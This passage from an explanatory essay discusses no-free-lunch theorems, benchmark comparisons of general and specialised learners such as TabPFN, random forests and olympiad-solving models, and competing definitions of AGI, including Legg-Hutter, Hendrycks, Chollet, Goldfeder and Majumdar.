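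The results are still poor in absolute terms. Using only the frequency of each character in English would bring the penalty on text below 5 bits. The DNA file uses eight symbols, because each of the four bases can be uppercase or lowercase, so assigning the eight symbols equal probability gives a penalty of 3 bits. Uppercase and lowercase letters come in long runs that mark repetitive stretches. Predicting these runs perfectly while treating the four bases as equally likely would give a penalty of about 2 bits, so a penalty of 2.29 is no evidence that the learner found any pattern in the bases.

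Cowsik and colleagues also trained larger learners, with up to about 25 million weights, and found that the penalty fell steadily as they used more computing power. They don't know whether this continues at larger sizes. The experiment also depended partly on natural data, because they used scores on text and DNA to choose settings such as how fast the networks learn.

The column for random programs is evidence that a preference for short programs is not enough. Those programs come from a distribution much like the one Solomonoff induction uses, yet training on them taught the learner almost nothing about text or photographs. Most short random programs do nothing interesting. Of 164 million, 1,526 printed an arithmetic sequence and none printed a Fibonacci, geometric, quadratic or cubic one. The generator had found all of these by its 512th round, whereas random sampling would be expected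 to take more than 53,000 rounds. Unless a learner has unlimited time to wait for the useful programs, it needs a further bias about where to look.

Cowsik and colleagues also trained learners on random artificial grammars, whose nested structure resembles that of language. This gave the learners a more specialised bias than self-play did, and they did better than self-play learners on text and code but worse on images, music, audio and speech.

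Self-play can also help a network learn from natural data faster. A network first trained by self-play needed 320 million bytes of training on environmental sounds before it stopped improving, compared with 496 million for one that began with random weights. For photographs, the figures were 421 million and 588 million. The difference in performance was much smaller by the end of training, and these figures exclude the computation used for self-play.

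### The objection from circularity

Ebtekar and colleagues do not dispute that real data sets and networks share a preference for low complexity, but they ask "low complexity relative to what, and why". Goldblum and colleagues argue from the past success of networks. By the meta-learning theorem, however, past success gives a learner without a bias no evidence about the next problem. Goldblum and colleagues therefore assume the kind of inference their argument is meant to justify.

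This is correct, and a better experiment would not help, because the difficulty is Hume's problem of induction. But the argument that minds cannot be general has the same weakness, because it needs the premise that no single bias suits many of the world's tasks. Experience is the only reason to believe that premise, so anyone who believes it must also accept experience that points the other way. For people who already trust induction in ordinary life, the experiments count as evidence.

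Ebtekar and colleagues also argue that training data cannot fully explain the results of training on random programs. However many outputs a network has fitted, the data do not constrain its behaviour on other inputs. If it then predicts speech, part of the explanation must be the network's design and the way it learns. For example, Mingard and colleagues' two networks fitted their examples equally well but differed on everything else. It is still unclear how much of a large model's breadth comes from this initial bias and how much from its data, but the small difference between untrained GPT-2 and coin tosses suggests that the data can contribute a great deal.

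The experiments show that one learner can have a useful bias for data as different as photographs, melodies and computer code, which is evidence against the claim that every domain needs its own kind of learner. They are weaker evidence about the world's problems in general, because people tend to collect data where they expect to find patterns. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that their observations may not hold for all data sets. Most of these experiments also measure only prediction, and a system that predicts many kinds of data well may still be poor at deciding what to do.

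## Comparisons of general and specialised methods on real tasks

If every learner's gains on some real tasks came with equal losses on others, learners compared across many real tasks would perform nearly equally on average. Researchers have run many such comparisons. The results show whether methods perform equally on the problems people pose, though not how they perform on all possible problems.

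### A contest of 179 classifiers

Fernández-Delgado, Cernadas and colleagues (2014), in *Do we Need Hundreds of Classifiers to Solve Real World Classification Problems?*, tested 179 *classifiers*, methods that sort examples into classes, on 121 data sets covering subjects such as heart disease, mushrooms, credit and wine. They ranked the classifiers by accuracy on each data set, from 1 (best) to 179, and averaged each classifier's ranks. The averages ran from 32.9 to 157.4. If all the classifiers were equally good, nearly all the averages would fall between about 76 and 104.

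The best method was a *random forest*, which trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions by vote. It classified 82% of examples correctly on average, compared with 49% for always guessing the most common class.

Yet this forest was the best classifier on only 12 data sets, and no classifier was best on more than 16. The forest came first overall because it was rarely far below the best, reaching more than 90% of the highest accuracy any classifier achieved on 102 of the 121 data sets. Picking the best classifier for each data set with hindsight would have given an average accuracy of 86.9%, less than five points above the forest's average.

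A very different method, the support vector machine, did almost as well. The forest beat it on 56 data sets, lost to it on 55 and tied on 10. But the forest's winning margins added up to 193.8 percentage points and its losing margins to 139.8, so counting wins alone misses most of the difference between the two methods.

Fernández-Delgado and colleagues cite Wolpert's theorem to explain why the best classifier will not be the same for every data set. But the theorem applies only to performance averaged over all possible problems, so the fact that different classifiers did best on different data sets is an empirical finding about the 121 they tested.

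### One network for many tables

Most of those classifiers started afresh on each data set. TabPFN, a neural network for data in tables, starts with a bias it learned beforehand. Its makers trained the first version on millions of artificial data sets, according to *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026). Each data set came from a *structural causal model*, a made-up system of variables in which some influence others. Given a new table, TabPFN takes in the labelled rows and predicts the missing labels without changing its weights. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) presented a version for small tables in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, published in *Nature*, and the newest versions accept up to a million rows.

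TabPFN is an unusually clear example of an inductive bias that comes from an explicit task distribution, because its makers wrote the program that generates the artificial tables it was trained on. The bias is useful to the extent that real tables resemble the artificial ones.

*TabArena* (2025) set up a continuing contest that can test this. It began with 16 methods on 51 data sets and has since grown to 89 methods. The table shows some of the standings from *TabPFN-3.5* (September 2026), a report by Prior Labs, the company that makes TabPFN. LeCun is one of the company's scientific advisers. *Elo* ratings work as in chess, so a method rated 400 points above another should win about 10 of every 11 comparisons between them.

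| Method | Elo rating | Data sets won, of 51 | Training time per 1,000 rows (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5-Thinking | 1910 | 13.6 | 2 |
| TabFM+ (also trained in advance) | 1823 | 8.4 | 9 |
| RealMLP (neural network), tuned | 1474 | 0.2 | 2,951 |
| LightGBM (decision trees), tuned | 1404 | 0.0 | 417 |
| LightGBM, default settings | 1178 | 0.0 | 2 |

If the methods performed equally well, their ratings would be equal. The method in the top row is rated 732 points above default LightGBM in the bottom row, so it should win about 98.5% of comparisons between the two.

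Again, no method is best on every data set, and the leading method comes first on only about a quarter of them. But using it on all of them adds little error. Switching from it to the best method for each data set would reduce error by an average of 4.8%, compared with 20.6% when switching from default LightGBM.

The tuned methods are the specialists here because their users adjust the settings for each table by trial and error. RealMLP needs about 49 minutes per 1,000 rows for this tuning and still performs worse than TabPFN, which needs two seconds. That time excludes TabPFN's long training on artificial tables, which its developers have to do only once.

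### Harder tables

Many contests use randomly chosen test rows, which therefore resemble the training rows. In practice, a hospital may want predictions for its patients from a method trained only on data from other hospitals. *Beyond IID* (2026), whose authors include staff of Prior Labs, added "grouped" tasks of this kind, along with tasks that require predictions about later periods and tasks with much larger tables. It compared three networks trained in advance, including an earlier version of TabPFN, with eight older methods on 142 data sets.

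The pretrained networks won on half of the data sets, and at least one of them matched the best older method on another 20%. The older methods clearly won on the remaining 42 data sets. The most successful single method came first on 19% of all the data sets. Most of the pretrained networks' failures were on data sets with grouped tasks or more than 100,000 training rows.

Prior Labs then adjusted its generator of artificial tables towards grouped data and other weak spots, and TabPFN-3.5 ranked first overall. As of September 2026, carefully tuned neural networks of an older kind still lead on grouped tasks, later-period tasks and large tables. When Prior Labs excluded tables with more than 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matched them on grouped and later-period tasks.

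Results on medical data are similarly mixed. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares TabPFN-3, the previous version, with XGBoost, another decision-tree method. On a diabetes data set, TabPFN-3 scored 0.842 and XGBoost 0.828, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. On intensive-care records from the MIMIC database, XGBoost scored 0.819 and TabPFN-3 0.792, a difference well outside that variation.

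A method with a broad bias can therefore beat separate tuning on most tables and still lose on a recognisable minority. Those losses are far too small to cancel its gains on the other tables, as a tie would require.

### Olympiads in mathematics and programming

Working with tables is only one kind of task, and the AI systems usually called general work mainly with language. Both specialised and general systems have attempted problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students with six problems worth seven points each.

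In 2024 Google DeepMind tested two specialised systems on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad. AlphaProof searches for proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step, and AlphaGeometry 2 solves geometry problems. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), they scored 28 of the 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People first had to translate the problems into formal language. The systems took up to three days on some problems, while students get two sessions of four and a half hours. They solved neither of the two problems in combinatorics, the mathematics of counting and arrangement.

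A year later, a version of Google's general model Gemini scored 35, enough for gold. Luong and Lockhart (2025) report in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that it worked in ordinary language and within the students' time limit. OpenAI's model also scored 35, and The Express Tribune's *Google, OpenAI earn gold at high school maths contest* (2025) describes both companies' models as general-purpose.

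The comparison does not show that generality beat specialisation, because the two systems faced different problems and the later one benefited from another year of progress. The systems were also more alike than the labels "general" and "specialised" suggest. AlphaGeometry 2 used a language model based on Gemini, and AlphaProof used a learning algorithm that had earlier mastered chess, shogi and Go. Google DeepMind gave the 2025 Gemini extra training in mathematical reasoning, a collection of good solutions and some hints on olympiad problems.

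This preparation may have mattered a great deal. *MathArena* (2025), which evaluates models on newly released contests, found that the models it tested scored below 40% on the 2025 olympiad. The prepared Gemini scored 35 points, or 83%. Some of that difference probably comes from computing power, but it hardly suggests that just any general model could have won gold that year.

By July 2026 general models had caught up. According to Chen (2026), in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*, a model from RedNote, a Chinese social media company, was the first AI model to get the perfect score of 42. Huawei's model also scored 42, as did seven of the 666 students. InternetUA's *Наздогнав людей. Штучний інтелект вперше набрав 100% балів на найвідомішому математичному конкурсі* (2026) adds that the investor Deedy Das gave the problems to four more models, from OpenAI,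 Anthropic, Moonshot AI and Axiom Math, and all four scored 42. Axiom Math is the only one of those four companies that specialises in mathematics, but because all four models got full marks, the results can't show whether the specialist's model is better.

Models still differ in how well they solve harder problems. The research organisation Epoch AI tests them on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult problems in four tiers. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that Claude Fable 5, a general model from Anthropic, solved 88% of the hardest tier in mid-2026. Early that year, an Anthropic model had scored below 10%.

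Programming allows a closer comparison, because OpenAI tested a general model and a tuned version of it on the same contests. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI's researchers prepared the general model o1 for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics. They trained it further on programming and designed procedures for generating many programs and choosing which to submit. These changes raised its rating on the contest website Codeforces from 1,673 to 2,214. At the olympiad, with 50 submissions allowed per problem, the tuned system did about as well as the median contestant. It reached the gold standard only when the researchers allowed 10,000 submissions per problem.

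The later general model o3 reached gold with 50 submissions and without the hand-designed procedures, and its Codeforces rating was 2,724. Tuning had improved OpenAI's earlier model, but o3 did better than both the original and tuned versions. o3 itself could still benefit from concentrating on contests. Goldfeder and colleagues accept that knowledge of a field becomes less useful to designers as computing power grows, but argue that a system still benefits from focusing on that field.

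### Proteins, chess and storms

Their best-known example is an AI asked to fold both proteins and laundry, which they argue is unlikely to match a specialist in either. They cite as evidence AlphaFold, the Google DeepMind system that predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Its designers built the network for this one purpose, and it far surpassed earlier methods. Biologists still rely on dedicated networks of this kind.

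AlphaFold's main rivals were other protein programs, so its success doesn't show how a specialised system compares with a general AI. Its later development suggests that some breadth can help. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins combine with DNA, RNA and small molecules, and it was more accurate than many earlier tools that handled only one of these combinations.

Chess is a clearer case for specialisation, because narrow engines use computation very efficiently. An engine such as Stockfish has a small network that only evaluates positions, while a large language model uses far more arithmetic to produce a single word. If an evaluation takes 200,000 operations and a word takes 200 billion, the engine can evaluate a million positions with the arithmetic the model uses for one word. A general model would have to assess positions extremely well to make up for examining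 so few of them.

A general training method can produce specialised players. AlphaZero, the algorithm behind AlphaProof, used the same self-play procedure to learn chess, shogi and Go, but trained a separate network for each game.

Weather forecasting also relies on specialised networks. Google DeepMind's hurricane model learned from decades of weather records and past storms, and it is among the most accurate methods for predicting a storm's path. Like AlphaFold, it competes mainly with other specialised methods, such as physical simulations of the atmosphere.

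These cases support the practical claim that when resources are limited, it is often better to build a system for one job. Goldfeder and colleagues also say that we should expect this from the no free lunch theorem, which is much harder to defend. The theorem does not account for limits on resources, and it does not rule out one learner being the best at both protein and laundry tasks.

Their other, stronger reason is that when a single network learns several tasks, the tasks can require conflicting changes to its weights, which researchers call *negative transfer*. But tasks can also help each other if they share some structure, as the success of TabPFN suggests. Which effect is larger has to be tested for each combination of tasks. A fair test for proteins and laundry would compare one network trained on both tasks with two specialists trained on one each, giving the two specialists together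 the same computing budget as the single network. The contests described here don't make this comparison, and none of them involves handling objects, so they provide no evidence about laundry.

### General systems that use specialists

Goldfeder and colleagues make an exception for a system that specialises internally, for example by sending each query to a suitable part of its network, as some large language models already do. This exception makes the claim hard to refute, because its defenders can describe any general system that matches the specialists as a collection of specialists. To a user, it is still one system that does many things well.

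A general system can also use a separate specialist. An assistant that can run AlphaFold predicts protein shapes as well as AlphaFold does, provided it uses AlphaFold whenever it should. If a specialist tool is right 90% of the time and the assistant alone is right 40% of the time, an assistant that picks the tool in 98% of the cases where it should will be right in 89% of those cases. The assistant then only needs to be good at choosing tools, which is a much smaller task than being good at everything the tools do.

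AutoGluon applies this idea to tables by training several specialised methods on each data set and combining them. In the September 2026 standings, its best version had a rating of 1786 with a four-hour time limit, over 300 points above RealMLP, the best of the older methods tuned on its own. Standard TabPFN-3.5, a single network that uses a shared bias across data sets, was another 80 points higher.

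Some systems can make themselves specialists in the problem they are given. During the 2024 mathematics olympiad, AlphaProof spent part of its three days generating variations of the problem it was trying to solve and training on its proofs of them, until it found a full solution. A general AI that can write and train programs can do something similar when it has time. This weakens the contrast between adaptability, which Goldfeder and colleagues favour, and generality, which they reject.

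### Choice of tasks, overlap and budgets

As in the experiments on people and networks, researchers chose the tasks in these contests. *TabArena* kept 51 of 1,053 available data sets and *Beyond IID* kept 142 of 1,128. Many of the rejected sets were duplicates or did not represent a real application. *Beyond IID* also required that methods for tables be a sensible choice for the problem. This requirement is reasonable if the aim is to advise practitioners, but it favours problems with patterns that such methods can find. Olympiad problems have a similar bias, since organisers choose problems that at least some students can solve in a few hours.

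A model's training data may also have included the test questions or similar ones. New contests reduce this risk, and in 2026 the olympiad's organisers gave AI companies the problems only after the students had sat the exam. TabPFN is trained on artificial tables, which keeps it from simply memorising the real ones. But its developer, Prior Labs, adjusted the artificial tables after *Beyond IID* exposed weaknesses, then tested the new version on the same benchmark, so some of the improvement may come from a better fit to that benchmark's tables.

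Unequal computing budgets make many of the comparisons hard to interpret. The olympiad's organisers could not confirm how much computing power the 2025 models had used, according to Popular Science's *Human teens beat AI at an international math competition*. In *Beyond IID*, the researchers could try only 25 random settings for each older method, and more tuning might have helped those methods.

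The best choice also depends on how quickly a user needs predictions. TabPFN-3.5 takes 0.44 seconds to predict 1,000 new rows, while CatBoost, a less accurate decision-tree method, takes 0.02 seconds. At those speeds, a bank with a billion transactions to check would wait about five days for TabPFN-3.5 and less than six hours for CatBoost.

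## Definitions of AGI tested against the theorems

Which AI system performs best can depend on the tasks used to compare them. Definitions of AGI also depend on a set of tasks, although many leave it vague. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997. Legg independently coined it in 2001 for a book by Ben Goertzel, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework from Google DeepMind. Researchers have since applied the term to very different ranges of tasks.

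### What the main definitions cover

Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence covers the widest range of environments, including every computable one. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) recommends it partly because it applies equally to people and machines. It also measures what matters for control, since the agent with the higher score would usually win if two agents' goals conflicted. The tie theorems don't apply to this measure because it gives simple environments more weight.

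Other definitions cover only what people can do. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) observes that AI researchers have debated general intelligence largely without reference to research on human testing. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is an exception. It defines AGI as an AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. It takes ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on test scores. Each ability is worth up to 10 points, and a total of 100 means the system is AGI. The definition leaves out physical skills, and it compares the AI with one educated adult, not with the combined knowledge of all of them.

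| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

The no free lunch theorems don't limit this definition, because its list is finite and people already do everything on it. The total score depends on how the abilities are weighted. GPT-5 averaged about 97% on knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, but 40% on the other seven abilities. If those three made up half of the total instead of 30%, its score would rise from 57 to 68. But the weights don't affect which systems count as AGI, because a system with full marks on every ability scores 100 under any weights.

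The list is less settled. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* says that existing benchmarks still miss parts of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with people. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) says that Hendrycks's definition leaves open whether an AI that performs only when prompted would qualify.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a graded definition of AGI in 2023. It has two scales, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. *Performance* is how an AI compares with people on a given task, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a target level. A "Competent" general system matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, according to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025). "Expert" and "Virtuoso" systems match the 90th and 99th percentiles,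 and a "Superhuman" system outperforms everyone.

To apply the word "most", we need a way to count tasks. Suppose a system reaches the target on six tasks out of ten. If we split one of the four tasks it fails into four narrower ones, it succeeds on 6 of 13, which is less than half. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a different objection from Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who say that Morris and colleagues treat generality as all or nothing. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel propose five levels of generality.

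OpenAI's charter, as Goldfeder and colleagues quote it, describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition weights problems by their economic value. Nobody would pay for a solution to the vast majority of possible problems, so a uniform average over all possible problems is irrelevant to whether a system meets the definition.

A bigger difficulty is that an AI's success can change the weights. Suppose an AI can outperform people at work worth $60 billion, but not at work worth another $40 billion, and so qualifies as AGI. If competition from the AI halves the price of the work it can do, that work is worth only $30 billion, or 43% of the new total. The AI no longer qualifies, although it has lost no ability. Using prices from a fixed date would solve this problem.

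*On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) defines intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. If two systems start with similar built-in knowledge and get similar practice on tasks their developers didn't know in advance, the one that ends up with more skill is more intelligent. Chollet objects to measuring skill alone because developers can produce it by supplying enough data. For example, a program could store good responses to many situations in a video game and treat each new situation like the most similar stored one. With enough examples it would play very well, but it would be no better at learning another game.

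This definition also needs a stated scope of tasks. If every possible task counted equally, practice would not improve any system's performance on new cases, and no system would learn more efficiently than another. Chollet calls the goal of AGI in an absolute sense "conceptually unsound". He recommends limiting the scope to human tasks and using tests that assume only the knowledge people are probably born with, about objects, agents, small numbers and basic geometry.

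### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues reject all these definitions. In their view, a useful definition must set a goal that is possible in theory, be general in a meaningful way if it claims to be general, and come with a clear way to measure progress.

They judge Legg and Hutter's definition infeasible because no agent with finite resources could do well in all computable environments. They also judge Morris and colleagues' definition infeasible. They call the definitions by Hendrycks and colleagues, Chollet, and Hassabis inconsistent because human cognition is not truly general. Hassabis defines AGI as a system that can do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do". OpenAI's definition appears twice in their table, once mistakenly credited to Morris and colleagues. In one entry they call it inconsistent because it covers only work with economic value,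 and in the other they say that nobody could assess it because the list of benchmarks would keep growing.

No definition of AGI could pass both of the first two tests as Goldfeder and colleagues apply them, because a definition that covers every task is infeasible and one that covers fewer is inconsistent. But a narrower definition is inconsistent only if "general" has to mean "universal". A general practitioner treats a wide range of complaints and refers some patients to specialists, and nobody thinks the title is a contradiction. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that wording matters when it names the goal of a whole field, because the belief that people are general has led researchers to try to imitate them. That is a reason to choose the goal carefully, but it doesn't make the narrower definitions inconsistent.

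Their case for infeasibility rests on the no free lunch theorem and on an argument about energy. They argue that if a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, the amount for each approaches zero. But the system doesn't have to treat all tasks equally. Suppose the tasks have weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. The first ten have 99.9% of the total, so a system could spend all its energy on them and lose almost nothing. Legg and Hutter's weights also have a finite total, so a finite number of environments accounts for nearly all of it. Some of these environments may still require more computation than anyone will ever have, since a short program can define a very hard problem. That is a good practical objection to the measure, but it doesn't follow from a no free lunch theorem.

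Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing AGI with *Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*. A system has it if it can learn to outperform people at any task people can do, and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly the system learns new skills. They say the idea is closest to Chollet's, but they reject the label "general" and the use of human performance as the benchmark. They see promise in self-supervised learning, which uses data without human labels, and in systems that build internal models of the world.

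They added the condition about utility to exclude a potentially infinite number of useless tasks. They mention economic value and societal agreement as possible criteria but leave the choice to others, calling it "largely orthogonal" to their arguments. The choice matters a great deal to their measure, though it may be irrelevant to their case for specialisation.

Suppose system A learns to fold proteins in one day and laundry in nine, while system B needs four days for each. If the two tasks count equally, B is faster, with an average of four days against five. If protein folding has 80% of the weight, A is faster, with an average of 2.6 days against four. The two systems tie when protein folding has 62.5% of the weight. We could avoid weights by judging each system on the useful task it learns most slowly, but someone would still have to decide which tasks are useful.

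The utility criterion in the definition of Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence introduces a task distribution, as prices do in OpenAI's definition of AGI. Without the utility criterion, Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence would cover every possible task and be as infeasible as universal AGI.

The proposal also has trouble meeting the criterion of assessability. Goldfeder and colleagues object that OpenAI's definition would need an ever-growing set of benchmarks, but testing whether a system can learn "any" human task would need at least as many. In both cases a random sample of tasks would be enough, if people could agree on which set of tasks to sample from.

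### AGI relative to four choices

Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that every claim about AGI should state its task distribution. The paper writes the claim that a system *A* is an AGI as

AGI(*A* | *T*, *μ*, *Π*, *B*).

Here *T* is a family of tasks, *μ* is a probability distribution over them, *Π* is a measure of performance, and *B* is a budget of resources such as computing power, memory and time. To qualify, the system must satisfy nine axioms, which cover breadth, learning within a task, transfer between tasks, combining tasks, robustness, autonomy, tool use, accurate confidence and obedience to constraints. The breadth axiom, for example, requires the system to reach a score of *θ* on a random task with probability at least 1 − *δ*.

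Most of the existing definitions leave some of the four choices open.

| Definition | Tasks | Weights | Performance | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | All computable environments | Higher for simpler ones | Expected reward | No limit |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Tests of ten mental abilities | 10% for each ability | Level of a well-educated adult | Speed is one of the ten abilities |
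| OpenAI | Economically valuable work | Only "most" | Better than people | Not stated |
| Chollet | A stated scope | Subjective | Skill gained | Built-in knowledge and experience |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | Human tasks and other useful ones | Not stated | Speed of learning | Not stated |

Majumdar proves that a system can be an AGI under one distribution of tasks and not under another, by assigning all the probability first to a task the system does well and then to one it does badly. This is correct, but Majumdar also concludes that no notion of AGI can be independent of the distribution, and another theorem in the same paper suggests otherwise. For a finite list of tasks, a system's lowest average score across all distributions is its score on its worst task, so a system that scores at least 0.9 on every task averages at least 0.9 under every distribution. The 100-point standard of Hendrycks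 and colleagues works this way. It depends on which tasks are on the list, but not on how common they are.

The paper's fragility result concerns small changes in the distribution of tasks. Majumdar measures their size by *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any set of tasks. He writes in the abstract that "arbitrarily small" changes can stop a system from being an AGI. But his proof shifts probability toward a task that the system fails, and the shift must be larger than *δ*, the permitted failure rate. If the breadth axiom permits failure on 5% of tasks and a system fails on 2%, no change of 3 percentage points or less can make it violate the axiom. An arbitrarily small change is enough only if the system already fails on the full 5%.

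Average performance is not fragile in this sense. If scores range from 0 to 1, the average score is

∫ P(score ≥ *t*) d*t*, taken from *t* = 0 to *t* = 1.

A change of size *d* alters each of these probabilities, and therefore their average, by at most *d*. A system that averages 0.90 will still average at least 0.89 after a change of 0.01. The sudden loss of AGI status comes from the threshold, just as a student whose mark falls from 50% to 49% can fail an exam while knowing almost as much as before.

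Rare tasks can still matter if failing at them is very harmful. Suppose one kind of failure is 1,000 times as bad as an ordinary one. If its probability rises by 0.1 percentage points, the average loss rises as much as it would from one more ordinary failure on every task. A scale from 0 to 1 that treats all failures alike would not reflect this difference in severity.

Many real changes are also large by this measure. If a hospital sees entirely new patients, the distance between the old and new cases is 1, the maximum, however similar the cases are. In that situation, neither the fragility theorem nor the limit on changes in the average helps predict how well a system will do.

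According to a related theorem, robustness is impossible if some disturbance lowers performance on any share of the tasks. The proof is valid only if the robustness axiom permits no failures. If the axiom permits failures on 5% of tasks and the disturbance affects 1%, the system still satisfies the axiom.

Majumdar also claims to rule out unlimited transfer between families of tasks. The supporting theorem compares a system's average score on *n* practice tasks with its true average on the distribution they came from. The expected difference is at most √(2*I*/*n*), where *I* is the amount of information the trained system contains about its practice tasks, measured in nats (about 1.44 bits each). If *I* is 50 and *n* is 10,000, the bound is 0.1. The theorem limits how inaccurate the practice average is expected to be, but it doesn't limit how well the system can perform, and it doesn't cover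 other families of tasks.

The remaining result is that no program can always determine whether a system is an AGI, so an AI can't reliably certify itself as one. Majumdar derives this from *Rice's theorem*, which says that no program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether their behaviour has a given property, unless all of them have it or none do. The theorem relies on some programs running forever. A system with a time budget has to stop, so an examiner could run it on every task in a finite list and calculate its scores.

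An endless list of tasks might make an exact answer impossible, but a random sample would still give a good estimate. A system that fails on 1% of tasks has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of passing all of 1,000 randomly chosen ones. Majumdar concludes that plans for an AI to improve itself by certifying its own generality are "ill-posed", but that would follow only if the plans needed an exact test that works for every possible system.

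The notation is more useful than the theorems. A prediction of when AGI will arrive is as meaningful as any other once the forecaster has specified the tasks, weights, standard and budget, though Majumdar calls predictions of AGI's arrival category errors.

### Generality without universality

Four researchers at the University of California San Diego think AGI already exists. The philosopher Eddy Keming Chen and his colleagues Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued this in *Nature* in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson's account for the university, they require AGI to have breadth across domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and to perform strongly within them. They do not require perfection or universal mastery, since no individual person has either. An octopus can control its eight arms independently and people can't, but the researchers don't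 think this counts against human intelligence.

Chen and colleagues sort evidence of general intelligence into three increasingly demanding tiers. The lowest is ordinary conversation. The middle tier is expert achievement, such as gold-medal olympiad results and PhD-level problem solving in several fields. The highest is revolutionary discoveries, which few people ever make. Chen and colleagues conclude that the best large language models have reached the expert tier, and that these models have general intelligence if individual people do.

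Goldfeder and colleagues could accept that conditional statement and still deny that people have general intelligence. Hendrycks and colleagues have more reason to dispute the comparison with people, because they gave GPT-5 no points for storing long-term memories. Chen and colleagues argue that intelligence does not require a body, since Stephen Hawking's physical limitations did not make him less intelligent. Memory is harder to dismiss in this way, because learning from experience is central to many definitions of general intelligence, including Chollet's. These disagreements do not depend on a no free lunch theorem.

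Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, measure generality separately from ability. They begin by giving each task a difficulty *h*, based for example on the resources needed to solve it. If *ψ*(*h*) is the share of tasks of difficulty *h* that a system solves, then

capability = ∫ *ψ*(*h*) d*h*,

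spread = √(2 ∫ *h* *ψ*(*h*) d*h* − capability²),

generality = 1 ÷ spread.

A system that solves every task up to some difficulty and none beyond it has a spread of zero and therefore infinite generality. The table applies the formulas to four imaginary systems.

| Tasks the system solves | Capability | Spread | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|
| All up to difficulty 2 | 2 | 0 | Infinite |
| All up to difficulty 5 | 5 | 0 | Infinite |
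| Half at each difficulty up to 10 | 5 | 5 | 0.20 |
| Only those between difficulties 5 and 10 | 5 | 7.07 | 0.14 |

By this measure, a system can be fully general without being very capable, or the reverse. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues compared 48 people with 12 computer programs on puzzles about patterns in series of letters. Two programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet did very well overall but were less general than most of the people, because they solved some hard series and failed on easy ones that followed other patterns. People were also more general than macaques and six neural networks at recognising distorted pictures. But on another benchmark, simple learning programs were more general than people with similar capability.

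Hernández-Orallo and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.03) between ability and generality among 496 people solving mazes. If greater ability required less generality, the correlation should be negative. Of 13 comparisons involving people, other animals and machines, only one showed a substantial negative relationship.

They also argue that limited resources favour generalists, whereas Goldfeder and colleagues expect them to favour specialists. If all tasks are equally likely and equally rewarding, a system with limited resources does best by solving the easy ones. With ten units of effort, it could learn ten tasks that take one unit each, or one task that takes ten. Specialising in the hard task is better if it is worth more than the ten easy ones together, as protein folding might be for a drug company. Whether limited resources favour generalists or specialists therefore depends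 on the task distribution.

Generality in this sense is relative too, because it depends on how we measure difficulty. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues analysed 419 classifiers that identified species of iris from measurements of the flowers. The most general was a kind of decision tree under one measure of difficulty and a support vector machine under another. For the letter series, they measured difficulty with a variant of Kolmogorov complexity, which depends on the programming language.

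### Fitness and other relative terms

Biological fitness is relative as well. A dark moth is more likely than a pale one to survive on sooty bark but less likely to survive on clean bark, so neither is fitter in every environment. Biologists still treat fitness as a coherent idea. They specify the environment, or leave it unstated when it is obvious.

Chollet compares intelligence with physical fitness. People who did well on a test of running, swimming or throwing would probably tend to do well on the others, yet even the fittest person could not survive on the surface of Venus. Human bodies evolved for a narrow range of environments, but people can also climb Everest, skydive and play basketball. Chollet concludes that the human body and mind are general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues call a contradiction in terms. It plainly isn't one for the body, since a doctor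 can truthfully say that a patient is in good general health without considering how the patient would do on Venus.

Doctors largely agree on what a healthy person should be able to do, but AI researchers don't agree on which tasks an AGI should be able to do. In Johnson's account, Chen and colleagues also complain that industry leaders often base their standards for AGI on profitability. A company that claims to have built AGI can therefore mislead people if it doesn't specify the tasks.

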